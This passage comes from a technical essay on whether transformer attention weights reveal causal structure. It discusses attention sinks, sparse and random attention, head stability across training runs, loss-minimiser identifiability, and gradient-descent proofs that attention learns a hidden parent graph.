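Sun and colleagues found the same effect in their 7-billion-parameter models, where gates removed most sinks and left perplexity almost unchanged. This worked only when the gates depended on the text so far. With gates that were the same for every input, the sink ratio stayed between 41% and 44%.

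### What a sink does to a causal graph

The method of Rohekar and colleagues reads a sink as a cause of everything that follows. Suppose every position after the first gives the same weight $w$ to token 1. However it distributes the remaining attention, the direct effect of token 1 on every later token is

$$G_{i1}=\frac{w}{1-w}.$$

This follows from the formula for the direct effects, $G=I-A^{-1}D$. The first column of $A^{-1}$ has 1 at the top and $-w/(1-w)$ everywhere below, because multiplying any later row of $A$ by that column gives $w-(1-w)\cdot\frac{w}{1-w}=0$. The first entry of $D$ is 1, so every entry below the top in the first column of $G$ is $w/(1-w)$.

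The sink also makes the later tokens look related to each other. The correlation that the method assigns to any two of them is at least

$$\frac{w^2}{w^2+(1-w)^2},$$

even if they have no attention in common apart from the sink. For the shares that Qiu and colleagues measured, the two formulas give:

| Attention to the first token | Direct effect of token 1 on each later token | Lowest correlation between two later tokens |
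|---|---|---|
| 83% (layer 21, no gates) | 4.88 | 0.96 |
| 46.7% (all layers, no gates) | 0.88 | 0.43 |
| 4.8% (all layers, gates) | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| 4% (layer 21, gates) | 0.04 | 0.002 |

With a sample size of 64, Fisher's test counts any correlation above about 0.32 as a dependence. Without gates, then, it would find every pair of later tokens dependent. With gates, the sink alone would connect none of them. (Real heads do not give token 1 the same weight at every position, so these figures are only a guide.)

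Holding token 1 fixed solves part of the problem, because the partial correlations between later tokens then depend only on the attention outside the sink. If token 1 is a start marker, leaving it out of the calculation has the same effect. If it is an ordinary word, the graph will show it as a common cause of the whole text, and a reader can't tell from the graph whether that influence is real.

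Rohekar and colleagues use only the last layer, where attention sinks may be weaker in some models. A feed-forward network cancels the first token's huge values just before the last attention layer in Llama 2 7B, but only after that layer in Llama 3 8B.

### Removing almost all connections

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, took trained language models and trained them further to use as few attention connections as possible. They put a switch on every connection between two positions. The model computes the probability that a switch is on from the query and the key. If it is off, the attention weight becomes exactly zero, which a softmax alone cannot achieve. Training then minimises the expected number of open connections, subject to a limit $\tau$ on the next-token loss:

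$$\min_\theta\ \sum_{\text{layers}}\mathbb{E}[\text{open connections}]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{loss}\le\tau.$$

If the loss is below the limit, the pressure to close connections increases, and if the loss is above it, the pressure decreases.

| Model | Loss before | Target loss after | Connections still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo, 7 billion parameters | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

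Both models ended within 0.01 nats of their target losses. Those targets are 0.02 and 0.04 nats above the original losses, which raises perplexity by about 2% and 4%, although Draye and colleagues describe the original loss as retained. The switches also change the architecture slightly, since rows of attention no longer have to sum to 1.

The models' attention still differs greatly. GPT-2 read 64 tokens at a time in this experiment, so an average head kept fewer than ten connections. Most positions in such a head attend to nothing, not even to themselves. The Intel group's formula divides each row by its diagonal entry, so it can't compute correlations for a row of zeros. The method would give a full graph for one model and no graph for most of the tokens in the other, even though the two have almost the same loss.

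The extra training changed which connections the heads relied on, rather than only deleting negligible weights. Draye and colleagues compared the open connections in each sparse head with the same number of largest weights in the corresponding head of the original GPT-2. Only about 5–10% of the connections were the same, versus 2–5% for randomly matched heads. Sinks also largely disappeared, and from the sixth layer on, the sparse model gave the first token almost no attention.

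The overlap was larger for whole heads. On two standard tasks, about 40–50% of the most important heads in the sparse model were also among the most important in the original. Draye and colleagues conclude that the extra training reorganises the computation as well as pruning it.

Sparse attention makes a model easier to study. When GPT-2 had to copy a letter from earlier in the prompt, explaining 90% of its preference for the right letter took 61 attention heads in the original model and 9 in the sparse one. Those 9 heads show how the sparse model copies the letter, but the original may copy it differently, because the two models' connections have little overlap.

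### Frozen and random attention

Sparse models keep the few connections they need, so their success does not mean that attention is unimportant. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, tested more drastic restrictions. In one model they left the query and key matrices at their random starting values and trained everything else. Its attention still depends on the text, because training can change the vectors that these matrices multiply. In another model they replaced each attention matrix with a random table that stays the same for every text. (Its entries can be negative, so it is not attention in the strict sense.)

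| Task | Standard | Frozen queries and keys | Fixed random table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition of ten-digit numbers | 98.58% | 100% | 100% |
| Recognising balanced parentheses | 95.80% | 97.38% | 96.17% |
| Sentiment of Yelp reviews | 90.55% | 90.86% | 92.56% |
| Retrieval from context | 100% | 97.01% | 11.24% |
| Repeated look-up | 99.99% | 96.73% | 48.58% |
| Loss on Wikitext-103, in nats | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.73 |
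| Loss on Fineweb-edu, in nats | 3.05 | 3.16 | 4.08 |

Models can still do the first three tasks under both restrictions, just as they could still do modular addition with constant attention. However, the model with random tables could memorise only 2.18 bits of arbitrary facts per trainable parameter, compared with 2.98 for the standard model.

The model with random tables, however, does no better than chance at retrieval. In this task, the model reads 1 to 30 pairs of a key and a value, then one of the keys again, and must give the matching value. The position of the answer changes from one sequence to the next, and a fixed table cannot change with it. The number of pairs is spread evenly over its range, so picking one of the values in the sequence at random would be right about 13% of the time. Repeated look-up requires several retrievals in a row, each starting from the result of the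 last.

A wide enough network could still, in principle, collect every token through a fixed table of attention weights and use its feed-forward network to separate them, as the three-token model with even attention did. But fixed tables did not work at the sizes Dong and colleagues trained, and on ordinary text they raised the loss by 0.95 to 1.03 nats per token. This is good evidence that the next-token loss constrains attention in practice by requiring some of it to change with the text and bring information from the right places.

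However, the constraint does not determine the details. Models with frozen random queries and keys still formed induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Their loss was still 0.11 to 0.29 nats higher than with learned queries and keys, so learning them does help. A very sparse model can also meet the constraint. Draye and colleagues trained a dense and a sparse version of Llama 3.2 1B on long texts, with about 0.4% of the sparse version's connections open. On two retrieval tests, the dense version scored 91.8% and 92.5%, and the sparse version scored 91.9% and 92.2%.

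### Training the same model again

Repeating a training run with different random starting weights is the most direct way to find out how much attention varies within one architecture. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, did this for 26 configurations of GPT-style models, changing only the random start within each configuration. They trained 50 copies of each model with two, four or eight layers, and five copies of each 12-layer model the size of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters). They rely on earlier findings that such copies often reach similar performance, so the losses are best treated as close rather than equal.

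The researchers gave both models the same prompts and compared heads by the cosine similarity of their attention matrices, which is 1 if the matrices are identical and 0 if they have no weight in the same places. Heads have no fixed order within a layer, so the researchers matched each head with the most similar head in the same layer of the other model.

In an eight-layer model with eight heads per layer, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer but fell to about 0.70 in the fifth. Allowing matches from any layer raised the scores only slightly. Similarity also dropped sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. In the deeper layers, the less stable heads tended to matter more than others in the same layer.

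A similarity of 0.70 may sound high, but sinks can produce it on their own. Suppose two heads both give 60% of their attention to the first token, and at every later position each gives the remaining 40% to a different token. Apart from the first row, their similarity is

$$\frac{0.6^2}{0.6^2+0.4^2}=0.69,$$

although they agree on nothing except the sink. Choosing the best of eight candidates raises the score further.

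Even a much higher similarity does not guarantee the same causal graph. In the earlier three-token example, the matrices with last rows (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) and (0.35, 0.05, 0.6) have a cosine similarity of 0.98 but gave different graphs.

Some features do recur across training runs. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) tracked heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia, a family of models with several published training runs. These heads tended to appear at about the same time in different runs, after roughly 1,000 training steps (two billion tokens), but the layers in which they formed varied considerably. A graph from the last layer could therefore differ between two runs that both learned to look back one token, as in the early and late models of the previous section.

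Comparisons between different architectures are weaker evidence, since their losses usually differ too. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, measured how much each head contributes to a model's total attention, weighted by the size of its output to the residual stream. They grouped the heads into ten bands by depth. The resulting profile had a rank correlation of 0.99 between two halves of a document collection, but only 0.37 between models of different architectures. Attention averaged over all heads agrees much better between models.

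In Bali and colleagues' experiments, weight decay made the heads substantially more consistent between copies. Layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable, and weight decay keeps those weights small. But weight decay is an addition to the next-token loss, so the loss alone does not explain the extra consistency.

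## What a minimal loss does determine

If the architecture can represent the true distribution, every model at the minimum loss assigns the true probability, $q(y\mid c) = p(y\mid c)$, to every token $y$ in every context $c$ that can occur. Two such models therefore make the same predictions in those contexts, even if their attention matrices differ. These probabilities determine every population independence between token positions.

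### From predictions to independences

Let $Y$ be the next token, $X_j$ an earlier token and $R$ the rest of the context. $Y$ is independent of $X_j$ given $R$ when $p(y\mid x_j,r)$ is the same for every value of $x_j$ that can occur together with $r$. A minimiser has $q=p$ in all these contexts, so

$$Y\perp X_j\mid R\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q(y\mid x_j,r)=q(y\mid x_j',r)\ \text{ whenever both contexts occur.}$$

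The next token is independent of an earlier token, given the other earlier tokens, exactly when changing that token alone never changes the prediction.

In the earlier example, tokens 1 and 2 are independent coin flips and token 3 copies token 1 with probability 0.9. The model with even attention predicts +1 for token 3 with probability 0.9 after (+1, +1) and (+1, −1), and with probability 0.1 after (−1, +1) and (−1, −1). Its predictions therefore depend on token 1 but not on token 2, which is correct for these texts, although a graph computed from the model's attention gives the wrong dependencies.

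Testing an independence that holds fewer tokens fixed takes more work, because one has to average over the tokens left out. To test whether tokens 2 and 3 are independent with nothing held fixed, one averages the predictions for token 3 over token 1. The result is 0.5 for either value of token 2, so the two are independent. Multiplying the next-token predictions gives the distribution over whole texts, so the predictions of a model that minimises the loss determine every conditional independence among the tokens. If faithfulness holds and there are no hidden variables, these independences narrow the causal graph down to a Markov equivalence class.

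The loss also puts a price on ignoring a token. A model that ignores $X_j$ can do no better than predict $p(y\mid r)$, and its loss on $Y$ then exceeds the minimum by

$$I(Y;X_j\mid R)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(Y\mid X_j,R)}{p(Y\mid R)}\right].$$

This is the conditional mutual information, which is zero exactly when $Y$ and $X_j$ are independent given $R$. In the example, ignoring token 1 raises the loss on token 3 from 0.325 to 0.693 nats, while ignoring token 2 does not change it. Ignoring a weak dependence raises the loss only slightly. If token 3 matched token 1 with probability 0.51, ignoring token 1 would add only 0.0002 nats, so a model could get very close to the minimum loss and still miss the dependence.

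### Contexts that never occur, and finite data

The average loss weights each context by its probability, so contexts that never occur do not affect it. Suppose again that token 2 always repeats token 1. The context (+1, −1) never occurs, so one loss-minimising model may predict token 3 from token 1 there, and another may predict it from token 2. Changing token 1 alone then changes the first model's prediction but not the second's, and we can't learn anything about the texts from either response. Experiments that change one word in a language model's input and keep the rest of the sentence have the same problem, because the result is often a sentence that nobody would write.

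The loss also barely constrains a model's predictions in rare contexts. Suppose a context makes up one in a million of all contexts and only one token can follow it. A model that gives this token a probability of 0.01 instead of 1 raises its average loss by less than 0.000005 nats.

Real training minimises the loss on a finite sample, whose frequencies differ from the true probabilities. In 100 texts from the coin-flip example, each of the four contexts occurs about 25 times, so the observed frequency of an outcome with probability 0.9 has a standard error of 0.06. That frequency might be 0.96 after (+1, +1) and 0.84 after (+1, −1). A model that fits the sample perfectly would reproduce this difference, so its prediction would change with token 2 even though tokens 2 and 3 are independent.

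This problem is much worse for long texts, because almost every long context occurs only once. The training loss is then lowest when the model gives a probability close to 1 to the token that came next. Few pairs of contexts in the training data differ in a single token, so the data provide little direct evidence about these independences. A model can still learn them by treating similar contexts alike, but the training loss does not determine which contexts count as similar.

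### A theorem for time series

For numerical data, one can ask how the prediction responds to a tiny change in an input. Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, study several series that influence each other over time, such as readings from different sensors. Let $x_{i,t}$ be the value of series $i$ at time $t$. For an earlier value $x_{j,t-\ell}$, they define

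$$H_{j,i}^{\ell}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{j,t-\ell}}\log p(x_{i,t}\mid\text{past values})\right)^{2}\right].$$

They prove that $x_{j,t-\ell}$ is a direct cause of $x_{i,t}$ exactly when this quantity is positive. The theorem requires four main assumptions:

- Hidden influences on a variable are independent of the past values that do not cause it, once its direct causes are known. (Hidden common causes are allowed as long as they meet this condition.)
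- No variable affects another within the same time step.
- The window of past values is long enough to contain every direct cause.
- Faithfulness holds.

The proof also requires the past values to have a probability density on a rectangular region, and $\log p$ to have suitable derivatives. If the derivative with respect to one input is zero almost everywhere in the region, $p$ does not depend on that input, so the input and the predicted value are independent given the other inputs. A zero derivative is the continuous version of changing one token and seeing no change in the prediction. The first assumption guarantees that $H=0$ for every past value that is not a direct cause, and faithfulness guarantees that $H>0$ for every direct cause.

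Suppose $x_t=0.8\,a_{t-1}+\text{noise}$, where the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5, and another series $b$ is strongly correlated with $a$. On its own, $b_{t-1}$ helps predict $x_t$, but it adds nothing once $a_{t-1}$ is known. So $H$ is 0 for $b_{t-1}$ and $0.8^2/0.5^2=2.56$ for $a_{t-1}$.

Despite the paper's title, the theorem is about the distribution $p$, so it applies to any model that fits $p$ well enough. Wang and colleagues point this out, and in many of their tests a convolutional network did about as well as their deep transformer. On medical series from a real-world benchmark, a plain two-layer network separated true from false links better than the transformer, with an AUROC of 0.87 versus 0.72 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

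### Reading the graph from relevance or from attention

Wang and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the next values of simulated series, with squared error as the loss. They scored each input's influence by layer-wise relevance propagation, which multiplies the input by a modified gradient of the prediction. They averaged the absolute values of these scores over many predictions and, for each variable, took the few inputs with the highest averages as its causes.

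They scored the graphs by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of reported links that are real) and recall (the share of real links that the method reports). Random guessing scored about 0.05.

| Simulated data | Transformer | Best of the other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, no hidden variables | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Nonlinear: monotonic functions | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Nonlinear: piecewise linear and monotonic | 0.73 | 0.40 |
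| Nonlinear: neural network, noise added | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Nonlinear: neural network, noise as an input | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Linear, ten hidden variables | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Linear, graph differs between 2 segments | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Linear, graph differs between 5 segments | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Linear, graph differs between 10 segments | 0.25 | 0.19 |

(The last three rows are for a million time steps. With 50,000 steps, the transformer's score for ten segments was 0.20.)

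The score of 0.60 with ten hidden variables understates how well the transformer did. The published precision and error counts fit a rule that always reports three causes for each of ten variables, or 30 links, although only about 13 real links remained among the visible variables. The transformer's 30 links included all the real ones, so 0.60 was about the highest score possible under that rule. The score for ten segments does reflect a failure, because the transformer found only 27% of the links.

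Wang and colleagues also tried to read the graph from attention weights. Attention gave much more accurate graphs in one-layer transformers than in deep ones, and it agreed better with the relevance scores. In deep transformers, attention revealed little about the structure the model had learned, even though the relevance scores recovered the graph well. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the way each layer mixes the vectors at different positions.

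The one-layer result describes what training tends to produce. A one-layer model with even attention can also reach the minimum loss, and its attention would reveal nothing. Relevance depends on the whole path from input to prediction, regardless of which layer or head carries the information. When Wang and colleagues moved each input by one standard deviation, the size of the change in the models' predictions correlated strongly with that input's relevance.

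### Which assumptions fail for text

Tokens are discrete, with nothing between "tea" and "coffee", so they have no density. The loss depends only on predictions at the embeddings of actual tokens, so it does not constrain the predictions' derivatives there.

In the coin-flip example, let each token's embedding be the number itself, and suppose a model computes the log-odds that token 3 is +1 as

$$f(x_1,x_2)=2.197\cdot\frac{3x_1-x_1^3}{2}+(x_2^2-1).$$

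For tokens equal to +1 or −1 this reduces to $2.197\,x_1$, which gives the true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. But the derivative with respect to $x_1$ is zero at both values, and the derivative with respect to $x_2$ is 2 or −2. Judging by the gradients, token 3 seems to depend only on token 2, when it depends only on token 1. Replacing one token with another would show the correct dependence here. A flexible enough network can minimise the loss in this way, though training may well favour smoother functions.

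Hidden causes are a more basic problem. Suppose a text has one of two topics with equal probability, and each of three words matches the topic with probability 0.9, independently of the other words. No word influences another, but the first two words still help predict the third. If words 1 and 2 both point to the first topic, word 3 also points to it with probability 0.89. If word 1 points to the other topic, that probability drops to 0.50. Even a perfect predictor must therefore use word 1, and the graph would have an arrow from word 1 to word 3 under the theorem's criterion.

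Word order can also make the criterion reverse an arrow. In "an apple", the noun influences the article, but a model that reads from left to right uses "an" to predict "apple". *CausalNTP* (2026) studies this kind of problem with sequences that list the variables of a causal model either in causal order or in another order. It concludes that choosing the order of the training sequences is not enough to make ordinary next-token prediction rely on direct causes alone, because either choice does harm when inference uses a different order. Its remedy is to change the objective so that the model's predictions from causally ordered sequences become the targets for the other sequences.

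The faithfulness assumption fails when words carry redundant information, as a Spanish article and its noun do about gender. The context window is less of a problem because a model can often read a whole document, but causes outside the document still count as hidden.

It is also harder to say what the variables are in text. Averaging over time makes sense for a sensor, which is the same variable at every time step. The seventh token is not the same variable from one text to the next, and almost any earlier position will matter to it in some texts, so a population graph over positions would contain nearly every possible link. Rohekar and colleagues avoid this by assuming separate causal models for every sequence, one for each head in the last layer. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that so many graphs would be hard to learn from prediction, since a million time steps were not enough to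 learn ten.

### Similar predictions and similar sensitivities

The cubic example shows that equal predictions on real tokens do not guarantee equal derivatives. Maiorca and colleagues prove that two models must have similar derivatives if they also agree near the real tokens and are smooth there.

Let $S_{ij}$ be the input-output sensitivity of position $i$ to token $j$: the size of the matrix of derivatives of the scores for the next token at position $i$ with respect to the embedding of token $j$. (These scores, called logits, are what the final softmax turns into probabilities.) Adding up the sensitivities to each token gives a profile of the text,

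$$u_j=\frac{\sum_{i\ge j}S_{ij}}{\sum_k\sum_{i\ge k}S_{ik}},$$

in which each $u_j$ is token $j$'s share of the total. The theorem bounds the distance between the profiles $u$ and $u'$ of two models:

$$\sum_j|u_j-u_j'|\;\le\;\frac{2}{\sqrt c}\,\inf_k\big(k\eta+2\psi(k)\big),\qquad \eta=\inf_{0<r<R}\left(\frac{2\delta}{r}+Mr\right).$$

Here $\delta$ is the largest difference between the models' logits when one embedding moves by less than $R$, and $M$ limits how fast the derivatives change during that move. The constant $c$ sets a minimum for how much every prediction depends on the last token read. The function $\psi(k)$ limits the average total sensitivity to tokens at least $k$ positions back, and it must approach zero as $k$ grows, whatever the length of the text.

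We can derive $\eta$ by moving an embedding a distance $r$. The two models' logits differ by at most $\delta$ before and after the move, so their average slopes differ by at most $2\delta/r$. Because the slopes can change along the way, each model's slope at the starting point can differ from its average by up to $Mr/2$. The slopes at the starting point therefore differ by at most $2\delta/r + Mr$. This sum is smallest at $r=\sqrt{2\delta/M}$, which gives $\eta=2\sqrt{2M\delta}$ if that distance is below $R$. The theorem applies this bound to the $k$ most recent tokens and uses $\psi(k)$ for the rest.

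The bound is loose. With $M=c=1$, $\psi(k)=1/k$ and a logit difference of only 0.0001, it guarantees that the profiles differ by at most 0.95, while the largest possible difference between any two profiles is 2. Maiorca and colleagues do not claim to have verified its constants for real models. They found that sensitivity falls with distance $k$ roughly as $k^{-1/2}$ to $k^{-2/3}$. If it fell this slowly at all distances, distant tokens would account for nearly all the sensitivity in long enough texts, which the theorem's assumption about $\psi$ rules out.

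A low next-token loss does not guarantee a small $\delta$ either, because the loss is not measured on altered embeddings. Still, the theorem's prediction held in practice. Among 26 pairs of models with the same tokeniser, pairs whose logits differed more on ordinary text tended to have less similar sensitivity profiles (rank correlation −0.88).

### An average that models share

Sensitivities are expensive to compute, so Maiorca and colleagues compare them with a simpler profile based on attention. For each token $j$, they add up the attention it receives from all positions and all heads, weighted by the length of what each head writes from it:

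$$a_j\;\propto\;\sum_h\sum_{i\ge j}A^{(h)}_{ij}\,\big\|v^{(h)}_jH^{(h)}\big\|.$$

In a single layer with its attention weights held fixed, head $h$ contributes $A_{ij}^{(h)}v_j^{(h)}H^{(h)}$ to position $i$ from token $j$. The sum of the lengths of these contributions approximates the sensitivity if the heads do not cancel each other out. In four trained models, cancellation made the total at most 17% smaller than it would be if the heads wrote at right angles to each other. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, attention tracked sensitivity only moderately well, with an average rank correlation of 0.635 between the two profiles. The theorem does not cover attention.

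Attention profiles agreed closely across 67 models from 38 families, with 0.27 to 117 billion parameters. On 850 documents, after removing the effect of position, each model's profile had an average rank correlation of 0.87 with the average of the other models. The correlation with the profile of a different document was only 0.02, so a pattern common to all documents cannot explain the agreement. The per-head shares described earlier agreed much less between architectures.

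The agreement seems to come from learning to predict text. In one training run of Pythia-410M, the correlation with four other trained models stayed near zero until the loss fell below that of a model that uses only the previous token, then rose to 0.84. Mamba models have no attention, yet their sensitivity profiles correlated with the shared attention profile at 0.42 to 0.47, compared with 0.50 for Qwen2.5-0.5B.

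An average can be stable when single matrices are not, because many differences between models cancel out. In the earlier example of two heads with the same values, the heads' weights and causal graphs can change while the sum of their attention stays the same. Summing over layers similarly removes the difference between fetching a token early and fetching it late, and weighting by output excludes heads that write nothing. But some differences do not cancel. When the values are 1, 2 and 3, for example, a single head can change its weights without changing its output, and this changes the average. Minimal loss therefore does not guarantee the close agreement observed in trained models.

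Nor is the profile a graph. It has one number per token, while a graph needs one for every pair. Consider two matrices for three tokens:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.5&0.5&0\\0.3&0.2&0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.7&0.3&0\\0.1&0.4&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

In both matrices, the three tokens receive attention totals of 1.8, 0.7 and 0.5. But position 3 attends more to token 1 than to token 2 in the first matrix, and more to token 2 than to token 1 in the second. The profile shows which tokens the model uses most, but not which predictions it uses them for. Maiorca and colleagues could only partly predict the shared profile from properties of the words (a correlation of 0.52). Grammatical role was the most useful property.

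### A causal model in the residual stream

Reaching a minimal loss can also require knowledge of causes when the training text describes interventions. Butkus and Kriegeskorte generated such text from 59,049 linear causal models, each with four variables and ten coefficients that could be −1, 0 or 1. Each model had a four-letter code. Some strings contained the code, up to two interventions and noisy values of the variables. Others contained the code, some observations and interventions, and the correct counterfactual values, which are the values the variables would have had under those interventions.

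A 12-layer transformer learned to predict the next token in these strings. For 1,000 of the causal models, the training strings included data but no counterfactual questions. The transformer's answers to counterfactual questions about those models still had an average error of only 0.016 for the mean, compared with 2.24 for always guessing the overall average. Butkus and Kriegeskorte conclude that the network must have combined causal structures it had discovered with a general method for answering such questions.

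To find those structures, they trained linear decoders to read each coefficient from the residual stream at the last letter of the code. The decoders did no better than chance (33%) in the first layer, but from about the fifth layer they could read many of the coefficients. The best accuracy in any layer ranged from 50% to 100%, depending on the coefficient.

Butkus and Kriegeskorte then altered the residual stream in layer 3 until the decoder's output for one coefficient changed from 0 to 1. In the example they show, the network's answers changed to those correct for the altered causal model. This is stronger evidence than decoding alone, because it shows that the network uses the information. It is surprising that the edit worked in such an early layer, where the decoder was right about this coefficient only 40% of the time.

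The variables of this causal model are not the tokens of the sequence, so a graph of links between tokens would not show it. The network learned the model from many strings, and it uses the four-letter code to retrieve it. The minimum loss requires correct answers to the kinds of question that occur in training. For the 1,000 causal models that had no such questions in training, any answers would have been compatible with the minimum, and the network reached the right ones because of how training generalises.

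## Whether training favours attention that encodes the structure

Training starts from particular weights and changes them step by step using the gradient of the loss, so the attention matrix it reaches is not a random choice among those compatible with a minimal loss. If training nearly always ends in attention that encodes the structure, the constructions in the earlier sections are correct but have little practical importance.

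### The compactness argument

Rohekar and colleagues suggest that training may favour attention that encodes the structure because a causal model is more compact than a model of surface statistics. Their only illustration is that if the weights of a surface-statistics model are spread uniformly over some range, a causal structure narrows that range.

Causal models can be compact. Specifying an arbitrary distribution over ten tokens with two possible values each takes 1,023 numbers. If the tokens form a chain, 19 are enough: one for the first token and two for each of the other nine. But the reversed chain also takes 19, so compactness does not determine the direction of the arrows. A network can also store the 19 numbers in its feed-forward layers and spread its attention evenly.

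A preference for compact weights may lead to uninformative attention, since few settings are simpler than $W_Q = 0$. The balanced-bracket experiments of Wen et al. give reason for caution, because a stack is the compact way to process brackets, yet most of their trained models had no stack-like attention.

The illustration about ranges can also support the opposite conclusion. If training resembled a random draw from all the weights that fit the data, it would be less likely to produce a solution that restricts its weights to a narrow range. A proof of the compactness argument would have to define compactness for a transformer's weights, show that the most compact minimiser has attention matrices from which the method recovers the right graph, and show that gradient descent reaches that minimiser. Rohekar and colleagues do none of this, and they present the idea only as a possibility.

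### Gradient descent on a task with a hidden graph

Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) prove in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* that training on one artificial task does encode a graph in the attention weights. The graph is hidden from the model and is the same for all sequences. Each position has at most one parent, which must come earlier.

Every sequence has its own table $\pi$ of transition probabilities. Each position's token is drawn from the row of $\pi$ for its parent's token, or from the table's long-run frequencies $\mu$ if it has no parent. The last token is random, and the model has to predict a token drawn from the last token's row.

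Suppose the graph links position 1 to 2, 3 to 4, 5 to 6 and 7 to 8, and the model reads "a c b a a c b a" and then a final "a". In the linked pairs, "c" follows "a" twice, so the model should predict "c". If it instead paired position 2 with 3, 4 with 5 and 6 with 7, the only pair starting with "a" would be "a a", and it would predict "a". The transition table changes with every sequence, so the model can't memorise it and has to learn the graph, then count transitions in the text it is reading.

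Two attention layers are enough for this. In the first, each position attends to its parent and stores the parent's token. In the second, the last position attends to every position whose stored parent token equals the last token. Averaging the tokens at those positions gives the observed frequency of each continuation.

Nichani and colleagues analyse a reduced version of this transformer. The first layer has one free score $s_{ij}$ for each pair of positions, so its attention weights $A_{ij}$ are the same for every text. All these scores start at zero, which makes the attention even. The second layer starts with a slight preference for positions whose first-layer average contains the last token. Raising $s_{ij}$ then gives the token at position $i$ more influence on the prediction whenever the token at position $j$ matches the last token. This lowers the loss if the tokens at $j$ and $i$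 tend to form likely transitions. Nichani and colleagues measure that tendency by

$$g_{ij}=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{x,x'}\frac{\pi(x'\mid x)}{\mu(x')}\,P(x_j=x,\;x_i=x')\right]-1.$$

Apart from an error that shrinks in long sequences, a small training step changes $s_{ij}$ in proportion to

$$A_{ij}\Big(g_{ij}-\sum_k A_{ik}\,g_{ik}\Big),$$

so a score rises if its $g$ is above the current weighted average and falls if it is below.

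When $j$ is the parent of $i$, the joint probability in the first formula is $\mu(x)\pi(x'\mid x)$, and $g_{ij}$ becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{x,x'}\frac{P(x_j=x,\,x_i=x')^2}{\mu(x)\,\mu(x')}\right]-1.$$

This is the $\chi^2$ mutual information between the two tokens, a measure of dependence that is zero when they are independent. For any other position $j$, $g_{ij}$ is at most the average of $i$'s $\chi^2$ mutual information with its parent and its $\chi^2$ mutual information with $j$.

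The data processing inequality applies to the second quantity. If two variables are related only through a third, neither can carry more information about the other than the third does. Every other earlier token is related to token $i$ only through the parent, so its mutual information with token $i$ cannot exceed the parent's. Under the assumptions of the proof, it is strictly smaller, and the true parent has the largest $g$ in the row.

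As an example, take two possible tokens and a chain 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 at the start of a long sequence. In half of the sequences each token repeats its parent with probability 0.9, and in the other half it takes the opposite value with probability 0.9. For the attention of position 4, the formulas give:

| Position attended to | Relation to position 4 | $g$ | $g$ minus the average at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
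| 1 | parent of the grandparent | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| 2 | grandparent | 0 | −0.26 |
| 3 | parent | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| 4 | itself | 0 | −0.26 |

(The grandparent's value averages 0 because it is 0.51 in half of the sequences and −0.51 in the other half.) At first the scores of positions 1 and 3 both rise, but position 3's score rises more than twice as fast. As position 3's weight grows, the weighted average rises too, and once it passes 0.41 the score of position 1 falls. Eventually nearly all the attention goes to the parent. For a position without a parent, every $g$ is zero, and its attention stays close to even.

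A second stage of training strengthens the second layer's attention to matching tokens. Nichani and colleagues prove that the loss then approaches its minimum as sequences get longer, and that the attention weight from each position to its parent is at least 1 minus a term of order $1/T$, where $T$ is the sequence length. The trained model also predicts well for transition tables unlike those in training.

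The proof needs many assumptions:

- Architecture: there are two attention layers with one head each and no feed-forward networks. Each layer appends its output to the residual stream instead of adding it. All weights are fixed except the position scores in the first layer and the token scores in the second.
- Initialisation: the first layer's scores start at zero, and the second layer's start at a small multiple of the identity matrix.
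- Schedule: gradient descent trains the first layer alone and then the second layer alone, using the exact average loss over all sequences.
- Data: every transition has a probability above some minimum, the distribution of tables treats all tokens alike, the parent's token makes a real difference, and a fair share of positions have parents. The sequences must also be long, and the graph cannot branch too much.

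The choice of which weights to fix has some experimental support. Nichani and colleagues first trained all the weights of two-layer models of this kind, for example with ten possible tokens and sequences of length 20, and found that only these two blocks and one block of the output matrix grew large. The first block matched the hidden graph for every graph they report.

The theorem is good evidence that training can favour structure, because gradient descent finds the parents of all positions that have them, although a near-minimal loss does not require the whole graph even in this setting. If half of these positions attended evenly instead of to their parents, the second layer would put little weight on them, as it does on positions with no parent. It would estimate the transition table from the other half, and that estimate would also be accurate in a long sequence.

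But the reduced model excludes most of the alternatives from earlier sections. It has no spare layer or head, and no feed-forward network that could separate the tokens that evenly spread attention mixes together. Its first-layer attention weights encode the graph, and each weight stands for a direct link. Rohekar and colleagues use the last layer and treat weights as total effects, so applying their formula to this first layer would give the wrong result, as it did for the previous-token head in an earlier example.

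Training recovers a population graph, which is causal only because the task rules out other explanations for the dependence. The gradient responds only to dependence, so training could also make one word attend to another because they share a topic.

### Several parents

Mutual information between pairs of tokens can miss a cause when a token has more than one parent. For example, in modular addition with all pairs of numbers equally likely, the answer has zero mutual information with either number alone.

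For graphs in which every position has either no parents or $k$ parents, Nichani and colleagues construct a transformer with $k$ heads in the first layer, each attending to one parent. In three examples with two or three parents, trained models converged to this arrangement. A proof is harder because the heads start out alike and training has to make them specialise.

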